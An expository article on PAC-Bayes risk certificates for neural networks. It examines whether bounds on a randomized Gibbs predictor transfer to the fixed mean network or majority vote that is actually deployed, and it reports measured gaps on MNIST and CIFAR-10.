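# Whether a guarantee on a randomized neural network holds for the fixed network that is deployed

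## What the certificate covers and what is deployed

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives the right outputs on a collection of labelled examples. A classifier's risk is the probability that it will give a wrong label to a new example from the same source. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because the distribution that produces the examples is unknown, but we can sometimes compute an upper limit that holds with a stated probability. Such a limit is called a certificate. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) gives the example that, with probability at least 0.99, the risk is at most 0.12.

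PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") is a family of results that yield certificates for very flexible models, including neural networks. In their classical form, these certificates cover a stochastic network, or Gibbs predictor, which draws new random weights for every prediction. The deployed network usually has fixed weights, often for good reason. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient must receive one consistent answer and randomly varying predictions would erode trust. The certificate therefore covers a different predictor from the one deployed, and whether the guarantee carries over depends on exactly what the theory bounds.

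### The price of choosing a network

If a network's weights were fixed before anyone looked at the data, its error rate on n labelled examples is an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes. Such an average is usually close to its expected value, which here is the risk, the network's expected error rate on new examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of the n examples, the risk exceeds the observed error rate by no more than √(ln(1/ε)/(2n)). The bound can fail for an unlucky sample, but the probability of drawing one is at most ε. The argument also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones.

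Training breaks the argument because it picks the network using the same examples. Among many candidates, some will make few mistakes on those examples by luck, and training favors candidates that make few mistakes. If there are M candidates, one can add up the probabilities that each one's result is misleading (the union bound), which changes ln(1/ε) to ln(M/ε). The resulting limit is often still useful. In Alquier's worked case, the best of 100 classifiers errs on 26% of 1,000 examples, and the limit on its risk is 32.2% with 95% confidence. He then considers a small neural network with 100 hidden units, weights restricted to −1 and +1, and images of 100 by 100 pixels. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a limit above 1, which is called vacuous because a risk can never exceed 1. With real-valued weights, M is infinite and the formula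 cannot be used.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln M by a quantity that can stay finite when the set of candidates is infinite. It compares two probability distributions over weights. The prior, P, is a distribution fixed without the data used to compute the bound. The posterior, Q, is the distribution that training produces. The price of the choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P,

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ ln(dQ/dP) dQ,

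that is, the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much more density Q puts there than P does. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as Q concentrates on places to which P gave little weight. In the finite case with a uniform prior, a posterior that puts everything on one candidate costs exactly ln M, so the old bound reappears as a special case.

In PAC-Bayes, the posterior need not follow from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule, as it does in Bayesian statistics. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as an "analytical device", which the learning algorithm may or may not use, and leaves the posterior unrestricted. The prior also need not be a single distribution written down in advance. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, centre theirs on the random weights from which training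 starts, and they note that this randomness does not depend on the data. One can even train the centre of the prior on part of the data, provided the bound is then computed on the rest. The example below uses such a data-dependent prior.

### The bound and how to invert it

The result behind most of the tight certificates for neural networks is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which Langford and Seeger proved in 2001 and Maurer later sharpened. Write L(Q) for the Gibbs risk, which is the expected error of the stochastic network on new data, averaged over inputs and over weight draws. Write L̂(Q) for the empirical Gibbs risk, the same average taken over the n examples in hand. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples,

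kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ) ] / n

for every posterior Q at once. The small kl on the left is the same divergence applied to two biased coins: kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It measures how badly a coin with bias p explains an observed frequency q. "For every posterior at once" matters a great deal, since it is what permits a training algorithm to choose Q after seeing the data, and even to choose the Q that makes the bound smallest.

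To turn the inequality into an upper bound on the Gibbs risk, one computes the right-hand side and finds the largest y, between the empirical Gibbs risk L̂(Q) and 1, for which kl(L̂(Q)‖y) is no greater than it. This y is the certificate. It has no simple formula, but a computer finds it quickly.

For example, with an empirical Gibbs risk of 2% and a right-hand side of 0.001, the inversion gives about 2.7%. A common shortcut instead adds the square root of half the right-hand side to the empirical risk, which gives about 4.2%. The shortcut is poor at the small error rates that good networks achieve.

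The empirical Gibbs risk also cannot be computed exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many networks. The standard remedy is to draw a large number m of weight vectors from the posterior, measure their average error on the data, and use the same inversion to turn that estimate into an upper limit. This step adds a second small failure probability δ′. The limit replaces L̂(Q) in the bound, and the resulting certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′ over the data and the sampled weights.

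### Why the weights have to be noisy

If the posterior Q were concentrated on the trained network alone, the Gibbs risk would equal that network's risk, but with a continuous prior P, such as a Gaussian, the bound would only limit this risk to 1. A continuous prior gives probability zero to any single weight vector, so Q has no density with respect to P and KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

Choosing a better prior does not help, as *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) shows with a short proof. Suppose a training algorithm maps each data set to one weight vector, and the weights vary continuously from one possible data set to another, so that no particular vector has positive probability. Any prior can put positive mass on at most countably many points. The algorithm outputs one of these points with probability zero, so the divergence is infinite with probability one. If the set of candidates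 is finite, the divergence for a point is only the logarithm of one over its prior probability, as above, but for networks of useful size that logarithm also tends to be too large for a useful bound.

Gaussians show how the cost builds up as the noise shrinks. Let the prior have mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of d weights, and let the posterior have mean m and standard deviation s. Then

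KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) [ s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ].

The first term grows with the distance that training has moved the weights, and the second grows as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior. When s equals σ, the second term is zero. Once s is well below σ, each further halving of the noise adds about d ln 2. For a network with a million weights, that is roughly 690,000, which the bound divides by an n of perhaps tens of thousands, so very small noise makes the bound too loose to be useful. Too much noise is also bad, because a network with heavily perturbed weights makes mistakes on the training data. A useful certificate therefore needs a posterior that is wide relative to the prior and whose networks nearly all perform well.

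The idea of building such a posterior around an ordinary trained network dates from 2001. In *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, Langford and Caruana took a network with two hidden units and measured how much Gaussian noise each weight could take before accuracy on the training data fell by a chosen amount, 1% or 5%. They then scaled all the noise levels by a common factor so that perturbing every weight at once reduced accuracy by that same amount. On training sets of 100 and 200 examples, their error limits were two to three orders of magnitude lower than those from the best bound then known for fixed networks, which were vacuous. Their limits apply to a distribution over networks built from the trained network, not to the trained network itself, hence the "(Not)" in the title.

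The method did not scale, since in a very large network most single weights hardly affect the error and their individual tolerances are impossible to estimate. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, dropped the weight-by-weight search and used gradient descent to adjust all the means and variances to minimise the bound itself. They trained networks with between about 330,000 and 2.4 million parameters to sort handwritten digits into two classes, using 55,000 images. The noise raised the training error from at most 0.2% to just under 3%, and the certified bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%. These bounds were loose, but as far as the two researchers knew, they were the first informative ones computed for trained networks with more parameters than examples. Like their predecessors, Dziugaite and Roy openly acknowledged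 that their results "actually pertain to the generalization error of a stochastic neural network", because generalization is computationally much easier to demonstrate for a randomized classifier. They would have liked to control the error of the mean network, but thought that going back from stochastic networks to deterministic ones "may require additional structure".

### Three predictors from one posterior

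Once training has produced a posterior there are at least three ways to label a new input x with it.

The stochastic network draws a new weight vector W from Q for each input x and applies the network with those weights to x, so the same image can receive different labels if it is input twice. The stochastic network's risk is the Gibbs risk.

The mean network is a fixed network that uses the posterior mean, w̄ = E[W], as its weights for every input. If the posterior is Gaussian, w̄ is the centre of the Gaussian. This is the network an engineer would most naturally deploy.

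The vote, or Bayes predictor, gives x the label that the largest share of the posterior's networks would give it. It is also a fixed function of the input, although there may not be a single network in the posterior that computes it. In practice, people approximate it by drawing a finite number of networks from the posterior and taking their most common label.

The mean network averages weights, whereas the vote pools outputs. For some simple models this makes no difference. If the model is linear, with output W·x, the average output is E[W]·x, which is the output at the average weights. If the label is the sign of W·x and the posterior is Gaussian with mean w̄, then W·x is Gaussian with mean w̄·x. When w̄·x is not zero, more than half the draws have the same sign as w̄·x, so the vote and the mean network agree.

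The identity fails for networks with more than one layer. The smallest example has two weights, u and v, and output v·u·x. If the posterior puts half its mass on u = v = 1 and half on u = v = −1, both networks return x, so any vote between them is unanimous. But the average weights are u = v = 0, so the mean network returns zero for every input. The Gaussian posteriors that people use for certificates are centred on one trained solution, so the differences should be milder. Still, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound contains no term for the mean network's behaviour, so it does not limit that network's error even when the Gibbs risk is small.

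### Which number does 2.79% limit?

*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the distinction. It uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 600 units each and more than 800,000 weights. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on half of the training images and centred a Gaussian prior on its weights. Starting from that prior, they trained a Gaussian posterior on all 60,000 images, which the theorem allows because it holds for every posterior. They computed the certificate on the 30,000 images not used for the prior.

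Their training objective, f_quad, is itself an upper bound on the Gibbs risk, a relaxation of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound that works well when the risk is below one quarter. With B for [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n), it is

f_quad = ( √(L̂(Q) + B) + √B )²,

where, during training, a smooth surrogate (a bounded version of the cross-entropy loss) replaces the count of errors so that gradient descent has something to follow. For the final certificate they went back to counting errors and inverted the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, with δ = 0.025, δ′ = 0.01 and 150,000 sampled weight vectors. The confidence is therefore 96.5%.

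The learned prior is much of the reason the certificate, 2.79%, is close to the empirical Gibbs risk, 2.04%. The posterior stayed very close to that prior, and the divergence divided by n was only 0.0010. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then evaluated all three predictors on the test images.

| Predictor | How it labels an image | Measured test error | Does the 2.79% limit its risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
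| Stochastic network | one fresh draw of weights per image | 2.02% | yes |
| Mean network | the posterior's average weights, always | 1.86% | no |
| Vote | majority among 100 draws | 1.89% | no |

The 2.79% certificate covers only the Gibbs risk, which the theorem bounds with probability at least 96.5% over the data and the sampled weights. The mean network and the vote also have errors below 2.79% on the test images, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A mean network with a test error of 4% would have been compatible with the same certificate.

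Even for the stochastic network, the 2.79% certificate needs a small correction, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried many training settings and kept the run with the smallest certificate. Accounting for a choice among C settings adds up to ln(C)/30,000 to the right-hand side of the bound. With a thousand settings this is about 0.0002, which would raise the certificate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. They judged the effect insignificant, which seems fair.

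The stochastic–deterministic gap is the Gibbs risk minus the risk of the fixed network deployed in place of the stochastic one. On these measurements it is about 0.16 percentage points for the mean network and 0.13 for the vote, which means about 16 and 13 fewer errors on 10,000 images for the fixed predictors. These figures favour deploying the mean network, but its 1.86% error is a test result with no PAC-Bayes certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that certificates tracked the test error of the mean network less closely than that of the stochastic one, which they explained by noting that "the bound is on the stochastic predictor". Extending the bound to the mean network takes a further argument. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) supplies one for smooth losses and finds that the passage to the posterior mean has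 "a precise cost".

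## What theory allows one to infer about a fixed network

The Gibbs risk is an average, so a fixed predictor can have a higher risk even when the average is low. Theory gives a simple bound on how much worse the vote can be, but it gives no such bound for the mean network without further assumptions.

### The vote costs at most a factor of two

For a labelled example (x, y), let e(x, y) be the share of the posterior's networks that give x a wrong label. The Gibbs risk is the average of e(x, y) over new examples. Now suppose that the vote gets an example wrong. Some wrong label then has at least as large a share of the networks as the right one. Two shares cannot add up to more than 1, so at most half of the networks are right, and e(x, y) is at least 1/2. The vote's error on this example is 1, which is no more than 2e(x, y). On an example that the vote gets right, its error is 0 and the same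 inequality holds trivially. Averaging over examples gives

risk of the vote ≤ 2 × Gibbs risk.

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, give essentially this proof for two classes and describe the result as well known. In the running example, the 2.79% certificate for the stochastic network becomes a 5.58% certificate for the vote. The confidence stays at 96.5% because this step involves no chance. However, the 5.58% certificate is loose, at about three times the vote's measured test error.

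No constant smaller than 2 would be valid for every posterior. Suppose that exactly half of the networks err on each input in a share 2r of the inputs, and that none errs on the rest. The Gibbs risk is then r. If a tie counts as an error, as in Germain and colleagues' work, the vote's risk is 2r. If a tie does not count as an error, we can suppose that 50.1% of the networks err instead of 50%, and the ratio of the vote's risk to the Gibbs risk is still 1.996.

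Posteriors like this are unusual, however. At the other extreme, slightly less than half of the networks err on each input. The vote then never errs, but the Gibbs risk is almost 50%, so the factor-two bound gives a useless limit of almost 100%. The thesis *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) calls the bound "pessimistic" because the vote averages away the noise in the Gibbs predictor.

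Doing better requires knowing whether the networks err on the same inputs, which the Gibbs risk does not measure. Germain and colleagues use the rate at which two randomly drawn networks disagree, which one can estimate without labels. Another family of bounds uses the vote of N randomly drawn networks. This vote approximates the full vote better as N grows, but *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) points out that the divergence penalty grows in proportion to N.

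These refinements have done little to tighten certificates. Leblanc and Germain compared them on twelve classification tasks, with votes over simple decision rules or decision trees. On eleven tasks, the plain factor-two bound was lower than every refinement they could apply. But each method trained its own vote, and the refinements sometimes produced votes with lower test error. On MNIST, for example, the factor-two method certified an error of at most 26.9% for a vote with a test error of 8.0%, while a second-order bound certified at most 44.7% for a vote with a test error of 4.4%.

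### No factor covers the mean network

The proof for the majority vote works because the vote misclassifies an input only when networks with at least half of the posterior probability also misclassify it. This does not hold for the mean network, which can misclassify an input that most networks drawn from the posterior classify correctly.

Suppose a predictor has a single random weight w, whose posterior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its output for an input x is (w² − c²)x, with c = 0.01σ, and the right label is the sign of x. (This is a two-layer linear network whose layers share the weight w, plus a fixed connection of strength −c² from input to output.) The predictor is right on every input when |w| > c and wrong on every input otherwise, counting an output of zero as an error. A Gaussian variable falls within 0.01 standard deviations of its mean about 0.8% of the time,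 so the Gibbs risk is about 0.8%. The majority vote over draws of w is always right. But the mean network has w = 0, so it is always wrong, and its risk is about 125 times the Gibbs risk. This ratio grows without bound as c approaches 0.

If the prior here is the same Gaussian as the posterior, the divergence in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is zero. With the 30,000 examples and δ of 0.025 from the running example, the certificate is then about 1.0%. This correctly bounds the risk of the stochastic network, but the mean network gets every input wrong.

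The mean network can also fail when every draw from the posterior is correct. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. The first unit outputs x₁ if it is positive and zero otherwise, the second does the same with x₂, and the network outputs the first minus the second. For positive inputs, the sign of the output shows which one is larger. Swapping the two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so a posterior with half its mass on each version has a Gibbs risk of zero on this task. But when the weights are averaged, both hidden units receive (x₁ + x₂)/2 and both outgoing weights are zero, so the mean network outputs zero for every input.

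A hidden layer with 600 units has 600! equivalent orderings, so averaging the weights of networks from separate training runs is a poor idea without first aligning their units. A Gaussian posterior around a single trained network avoids this problem, but not the first one.

In the first example, the failure is confined to a tiny interval around the mean, but in high dimensions random draws miss a much larger region. If each of 800,000 weights has independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation s, a draw lies about 894s from the mean. This distance varies so little that the probability of landing within 890s is less than one in a billion. Networks within that radius, including the mean network, could in principle all fail without any detectable effect on the Gibbs risk. There is no reason to think that trained networks behave like this, and testing the mean network once on labelled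 data would reveal if it were always wrong. The examples show only that the mean network's risk cannot be inferred from the Gibbs risk alone. A valid inference also needs either an assumption about how the error varies with the weights or some measurement on the mean network itself.

### One network drawn once and kept

An engineer could also create a fixed network by drawing one weight vector from the posterior, saving it, and using it for every input. If the Gibbs risk is not zero, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of drawing a network with a risk above k times the Gibbs risk is less than 1/k. Otherwise, those networks alone would push the average risk above its actual value.

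If the Gibbs risk is at most 2.79%, at least half of the draws have a risk of at most 5.58%, and at least nine tenths have a risk of at most 27.9%. The certificate holds with probability at least 96.5%, and the draw has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the 27.9% limit, so the saved network's risk is at most 27.9% with probability at least 86.5%. Reducing the allowed chance of a bad draw to 5% raises the limit to 55.8%, which is too weak to be very useful.

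Markov's inequality is weak because it allows for the extreme case where one tenth of the networks have ten times the average risk and the rest are perfect. Networks scattered around one trained solution probably have much more similar risks, but the certificate does not establish that. Disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds apply directly to a single draw, so they do not need Markov's inequality. However, Leblanc and Germain note that these bounds also cover a classifier drawn at random, not one that somebody picked. Drawing ten networks and keeping a favourite weakens the Markov argument too, because the chance that at least one of the ten is bad can be up to ten times the chance for a single draw.

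Storing more than one network improves the guarantee. The factor-two proof applies to any collection of networks, so a vote among 100 randomly drawn networks has at most twice their average risk. That average may exceed the Gibbs risk by chance. If the Gibbs risk is at most 2.79%, a standard concentration inequality limits the average to about 7.7% with 95% probability over the draws, which limits the vote's risk to about 15%. With 10,000 networks, the limit on the vote's risk falls to about 6.4%, close to the 5.58% for the full vote, but few people would want to store and run that many.

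### An exact relation for any fixed predictor

The vote and the mean network are special cases of one identity, which Leblanc and Germain state for any fixed predictor h. Let a be the average error of the stochastic network on the inputs that h gets right, and let b be its average error on the inputs that h gets wrong. The Gibbs risk L(Q) is a weighted average of the two,

L(Q) = b·L(h) + a·(1 − L(h)),

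where L(h) is the risk of h. If a and b differ, one can solve for it:

L(h) = (L(Q) − a) / (b − a).

For example, suppose that L(Q) is 2.02%, and that on average a = 80% of the posterior errs on inputs that h gets wrong and b = 0.54% errs on inputs that h gets right. Then L(h) = (0.0202 − 0.0054)/(0.80 − 0.0054), or 1.86%. The two risks match the measured test errors of the stochastic and mean networks in the running example, but the values of a and b are invented, and many other pairs would give the same risks.

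In practice one has only upper limits on L(Q), so bounding L(h) also requires lower limits on a and b. As long as b is larger than L(Q), lowering either of them raises L(h). The smallest possible a is zero, which gives L(h) ≤ L(Q)/b. If b is at least 0.8, the 2.79% certificate limits the fixed predictor's error to 3.5%. If b is only known to be at least 0.5, the limit is 5.58%. This is the factor-two bound for the majority vote, where b is at least 0.5 because at least half of the posterior errs whenever the vote does. In the single-weight example, the mean network is wrong everywhere, so b equals the Gibbs risk of 0.8% and the limit is 100%.

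Replacing the stochastic network with the mean network is risky when the mean network makes errors that most networks drawn from the posterior do not. If most draws share each of the mean network's errors, its error rate cannot be much higher than the certified bound.

Leblanc and Germain prove a version of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound that can certify a lower limit on b, but it has two drawbacks. Only the inputs that h gets wrong carry information about b, so the bound divides by the number of mistakes instead of the number of examples. A network that errs on 1.86% of 30,000 images makes about 560 mistakes, and dividing by 560 instead of 30,000 makes the right-hand side more than 50 times as large. The bound also requires h to be fixed before the data are seen, which rules out the mean of a posterior trained on those data. For a network that is fixed beforehand, one can simply count its errors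 on the examples and apply Hoeffding's inequality.

They therefore turn to cases in which b has a guaranteed minimum whatever the data. With three voters of equal weight, the majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, so b is at least 2/3 and the factor of two drops to 1.5. With unequal weights, b is at least the weight of the heavier group in the most even split of the voters. This barely lowers the factor for a large committee of networks with equal votes, because 101 voters can split 51 to 50, which gives a factor of 1.98.

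On all twelve tasks, the resulting certificates were at least as low as those from the alternatives, and often about half as large. However, some of the certified votes had high test error. On MNIST, the new method gave a certificate of 23.6% for a vote with a test error of 22.6%, while the factor-two method gave 26.9% for a vote with a test error of 8.0%. Most users would prefer the second vote. The new method favors votes that cannot split evenly, such as one in which a single member has all the weight, and this probably partly explains why the certificates were often halved. Leblanc and Germain leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

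### What smoothness adds for the mean network

If the loss were a convex function of the weights, Jensen's inequality would guarantee that the mean network's loss is at most the average loss of the stochastic network, so any certificate on that average would apply unchanged to the mean network. But a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and the number of errors is not convex even for a linear classifier.

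Lemire Paquin and colleagues replace convexity with an exact accounting. They define the Jensen gap as the loss at the mean weights minus the average loss over the posterior, which is the stochastic–deterministic gap with its sign reversed. Let L now stand for the expected value of any loss on new data, let L̂ be its average on the sample, and let w̄ be the mean weights. Their starting point is the identity

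L(w̄) = L(Q) + [L(w̄) − L(Q)].

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term, L(Q), to L̂(Q) plus a complexity term C. Adding and subtracting L̂(w̄) then gives

L(w̄) ≤ L̂(w̄) + C + Ω, where Ω = [L(w̄) − L(Q)] − [L̂(w̄) − L̂(Q)].

Ω is the Jensen gap on new data minus the Jensen gap on the sample. Suppose the mean network's loss is 0.2 points lower than the stochastic network's on the sample, but only 0.1 points lower on new data. Then Ω is 0.1 points. Ω is small even when the two predictors' losses differ greatly, provided they differ by about the same amount on the sample as on new data. In the single-weight example, the mean network is wrong on every input, in the sample and outside it, and Ω is zero. The bound correctly exceeds 100% because it includes the mean network's own sample loss.

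The argument so far needs only the usual PAC-Bayes conditions, but Ω is unknown because it depends on new data. To bound Ω for all possible mean networks at once, Lemire Paquin and colleagues assume stronger conditions. The loss must be smooth in the network's outputs, so that neither the loss nor its slope changes too abruptly. The outputs must be twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which rules out the popular ReLU units (they output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero). The posterior must be Gaussian with equal noise σ in every weight, and the mean weights must lie within a fixed distance R of the origin. The bound also requires uniform limits on the network's first and second derivatives and on the size of the Jensen gap, which must be at most σ²B for some constant B. The extra terms then shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the first grows with R, σ, and two measures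 of how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights.

The bound applies to a smooth loss that is never smaller than the count of errors, because the count itself is not smooth. An upper limit on this loss also limits the error rate, though somewhat more loosely.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and smooth units on MNIST. At the true sample size, their optimised bound and the margin bound they compared it with were both 1, so neither was informative. To compare the two, they evaluated both as if the sample contained 6 billion or 100 billion examples, at least 100,000 times the size of the MNIST training set. They also replaced some theoretical maxima with the largest values seen during training, and they state that the results are not guarantees. Their bound grew more slowly than the margin bound as they widened the hidden layer. It rose roughly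 as the width to the power 0.27 or 0.38, depending on the learning rate, against 0.76 or 0.46 for the margin bound. Both bounds rose even though the test error fell slightly over the same range of widths.

The margin bound in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021) is the other main way to obtain a guarantee for a fixed network. It requires that the fixed network classify most training examples correctly by a clear margin, and that the random networks' outputs stay close to the fixed network's with high probability. The paper's results include a bound for deep ReLU networks.

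A simpler calculation suggests why the mean network might do better than the stochastic one. Let the posterior be Gaussian with mean w̄ and standard deviation σ in every weight, and write a draw as w̄ + σu, where u is standard Gaussian noise. For a smooth loss and small σ,

L(w̄ + σu) = L(w̄) + σ u·∇L(w̄) + (σ²/2) uᵀHu + higher-order terms,

where ∇L is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at w̄. Averaging over u removes the gradient term, because the noise has mean zero. It also removes the off-diagonal entries of H, because the noise in different weights is independent. What remains is

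L(Q) − L(w̄) ≈ (σ²/2) · trace(H).

The left-hand side is the stochastic–deterministic gap, measured in the smooth loss. At a minimum of the loss, the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, so the trace cannot be negative. To this order, the mean network's loss is therefore no higher than the randomized network's average loss. With a trace of 200 and a σ of 0.01, the gap is about 0.01.

This falls short of a proof for three reasons. Training aims to minimize the loss on the sample, while the formula uses the curvature of the loss on new data. The higher-order terms may also matter, because a useful certificate requires a fairly wide posterior and small contributions from hundreds of thousands of weights add up. Finally, a lower smooth loss does not always mean fewer errors.

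Certificate training minimises a bound built on the average loss around w̄, not the loss at w̄ itself, and that average can be low even where the loss has a peak. For example, with inputs of +1 and −1 and the usual logistic loss, the single-weight predictor's loss has zero slope at w = 0 and a second derivative of about −1, so the expansion correctly gives the mean network a higher loss than its close neighbours. Trusting the sign of the gap therefore requires knowing the curvature at the actual posterior mean.

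### When the posterior is the true Bayesian one

One can infer much more about a fixed network if the posterior comes from applying Bayes' rule to a correct prior. A prior is correct here if the true labeling rule was drawn at random from it and labels the inputs without noise. Given the data, the true rule then has the same distribution as a draw from the posterior.

Take two classes, and let p be the share of the posterior that gives an input its more popular label. The true rule disagrees with the vote with probability 1 − p. The stochastic network errs when its draw and the true rule fall on opposite sides, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Since p is between 1/2 and 1,

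1 − p ≤ 2p(1 − p) ≤ 2(1 − p).

The vote's error, averaged over inputs and over the true rules that remain possible, is therefore no higher than the stochastic network's and no less than half of it. For an arbitrary posterior, the vote's error can be higher than the stochastic network's, but at most twice as high.

For the perceptron, a network with a single layer that outputs the sign of a weighted sum, one can calculate the ratio. Suppose there are very many weights and the inputs favour no direction. Two perceptrons then disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by π. If all weight vectors are scaled to length 1, the cosine of the angle between two draws from the posterior is nearly the same for every pair, because there are so many weights. Call this cosine ρ. The true rule behaves like one more draw, so the Gibbs error is arccos(ρ)/π. The average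 of many draws has length √ρ, and its inner product with the true weight vector is ρ. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore ρ/√ρ = √ρ, and the mean perceptron's error is arccos(√ρ)/π.

At ρ = 0.5, the stochastic perceptron errs on 33.3% of inputs and the mean perceptron on 25%. At ρ = 0.99, they err on 4.5% and 3.2%. As ρ approaches 1, arccos(ρ) behaves like √(2(1 − ρ)) and arccos(√ρ) like √(1 − ρ), so the ratio of their error rates tends to √2. The mean perceptron also matches the vote in this setting. *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* cites proofs that the two agree on almost all inputs when one averages over many draws.

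With more layers, the vote keeps its advantage, but the mean network no longer shares it. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* notes that the vote minimises the probability of error under the true posterior, and that usually no single network of the same kind can reproduce its answers. Even for the vote, the result does not apply to the running example, because it assumes that the rule behind the true labels is a random draw from the prior, which is implausible for handwritten digits and the prior used there.

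## Measured errors of the random, mean and voting networks

In theory, a mean network can be far worse than the stochastic network built around it, or it can be better, so only measurement can show which happens with trained networks. The most detailed measurements come from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whose tables include the running example with its 2.79% certificate. They tested the stochastic network, the mean network and the vote from each of 56 trained posteriors on 10,000 test images.

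### The design

Thirty-two of the posteriors classify MNIST digits. They use either the fully connected network of the running example or a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The other 24 classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The CIFAR-10 networks are all convolutional, with 9, 13 or 15 layers and about 6, 10 or 13 million weights respectively.

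Half of the MNIST posteriors have a random prior, centred on the random weights that training starts from. The other half have a learnt prior, centred on a network trained on 50% of the training images. All the CIFAR-10 priors are learnt, from 50% or 70% of the training images.

Each combination of network and prior appears with four training objectives. One is f_quad, from the running example. With B defined as it was there, the others are

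f_classic = L̂(Q) + √B,

f_lambda = L̂(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + 2B/(λ(1 − λ/2)),

f_bbb = L̂(Q) + η·KL(Q‖P)/n.

In f_lambda, λ is a number between 0 and 2 that training adjusts along with the weights. f_classic and f_lambda are upper bounds on the Gibbs risk, like f_quad. The last objective, f_bbb, comes from Bayesian work on neural networks and is not a bound, because its factor η (0.1 in the main experiments) reduces the divergence term. Its certificates are still valid because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to compute every certificate after training.

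Each row in their tables describes a single run, the one with the lowest certificate for that combination. These are the results for f_quad, in percent, with the stochastic–deterministic gap for the mean network in percentage points:

| Data and network | Prior | Certificate | Stochastic | Mean | Vote | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random | 31.55 | 9.21 | 5.58 | 5.72 | +3.63 |
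| MNIST, fully connected | learnt, 50% | 2.79 | 2.02 | 1.86 | 1.89 | +0.16 |
| MNIST, convolutional | random | 21.65 | 5.13 | 2.57 | 2.61 | +2.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional | learnt, 50% | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.04 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | learnt, 50% | 30.34 | 24.52 | 24.39 | 24.13 | +0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | learnt, 70% | 25.02 | 21.37 | 21.37 | 21.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | learnt, 50% | 22.56 | 18.09 | 17.88 | 17.83 | +0.21 |
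| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | learnt, 70% | 18.32 | 15.68 | 15.53 | 15.46 | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learnt, 50% | 21.74 | 16.68 | 16.62 | 16.53 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learnt, 70% | 18.06 | 14.63 | 14.69 | 14.49 | −0.06 |

With random priors, the stochastic network makes far more errors than the mean network, about twice as many in the convolutional case. The two make similar numbers of errors when the priors are learnt, and on the convolutional MNIST network they differ by one image in 10,000.

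The other objectives show the same contrast. In the main experiments with Gaussian noise on MNIST, the gap ranges from 0.66 to 5.60 points for random priors and from −0.01 to 0.41 points for learnt ones. Replacing the Gaussian distributions with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, changes little. Over all 24 CIFAR-10 posteriors, the gap ranges from −0.21 to +1.00 points and averages 0.17. The mean network has the lower error in 16 of them, the same error in one, and the higher error in seven, five of which belong to the 15-layer network.

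A positive gap means that the fixed network is better than the certified one, so only a negative gap is a safety concern. No mean network in the 56 rows did worse than its stochastic counterpart by more than 0.21 points. All 56 also had a test error below the certificate, although no theorem required this. The smallest margin, on the convolutional MNIST network, was half a percentage point, about five times the sampling error. Most of the margin comes from slack in the certificates, however, so a tighter certificate would leave less room for a negative gap.

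### Why the prior matters so much

Random and learnt priors differ because moving the posterior's mean increases the divergence between Gaussians more when the prior's noise σ is small. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.1 down to 0.005, and the same move adds 400 times as much to the divergence at 0.005 as at 0.1.

A random prior is centred on an untrained network, which misclassifies about 90% of the digits. The posterior must move far from there, which adds little to the bound only if σ is large. Making the posterior much narrower than the prior also loosens the bound, so the noise stays large. As a result, the mean network classifies well, but individual networks drawn from the posterior make many more mistakes.

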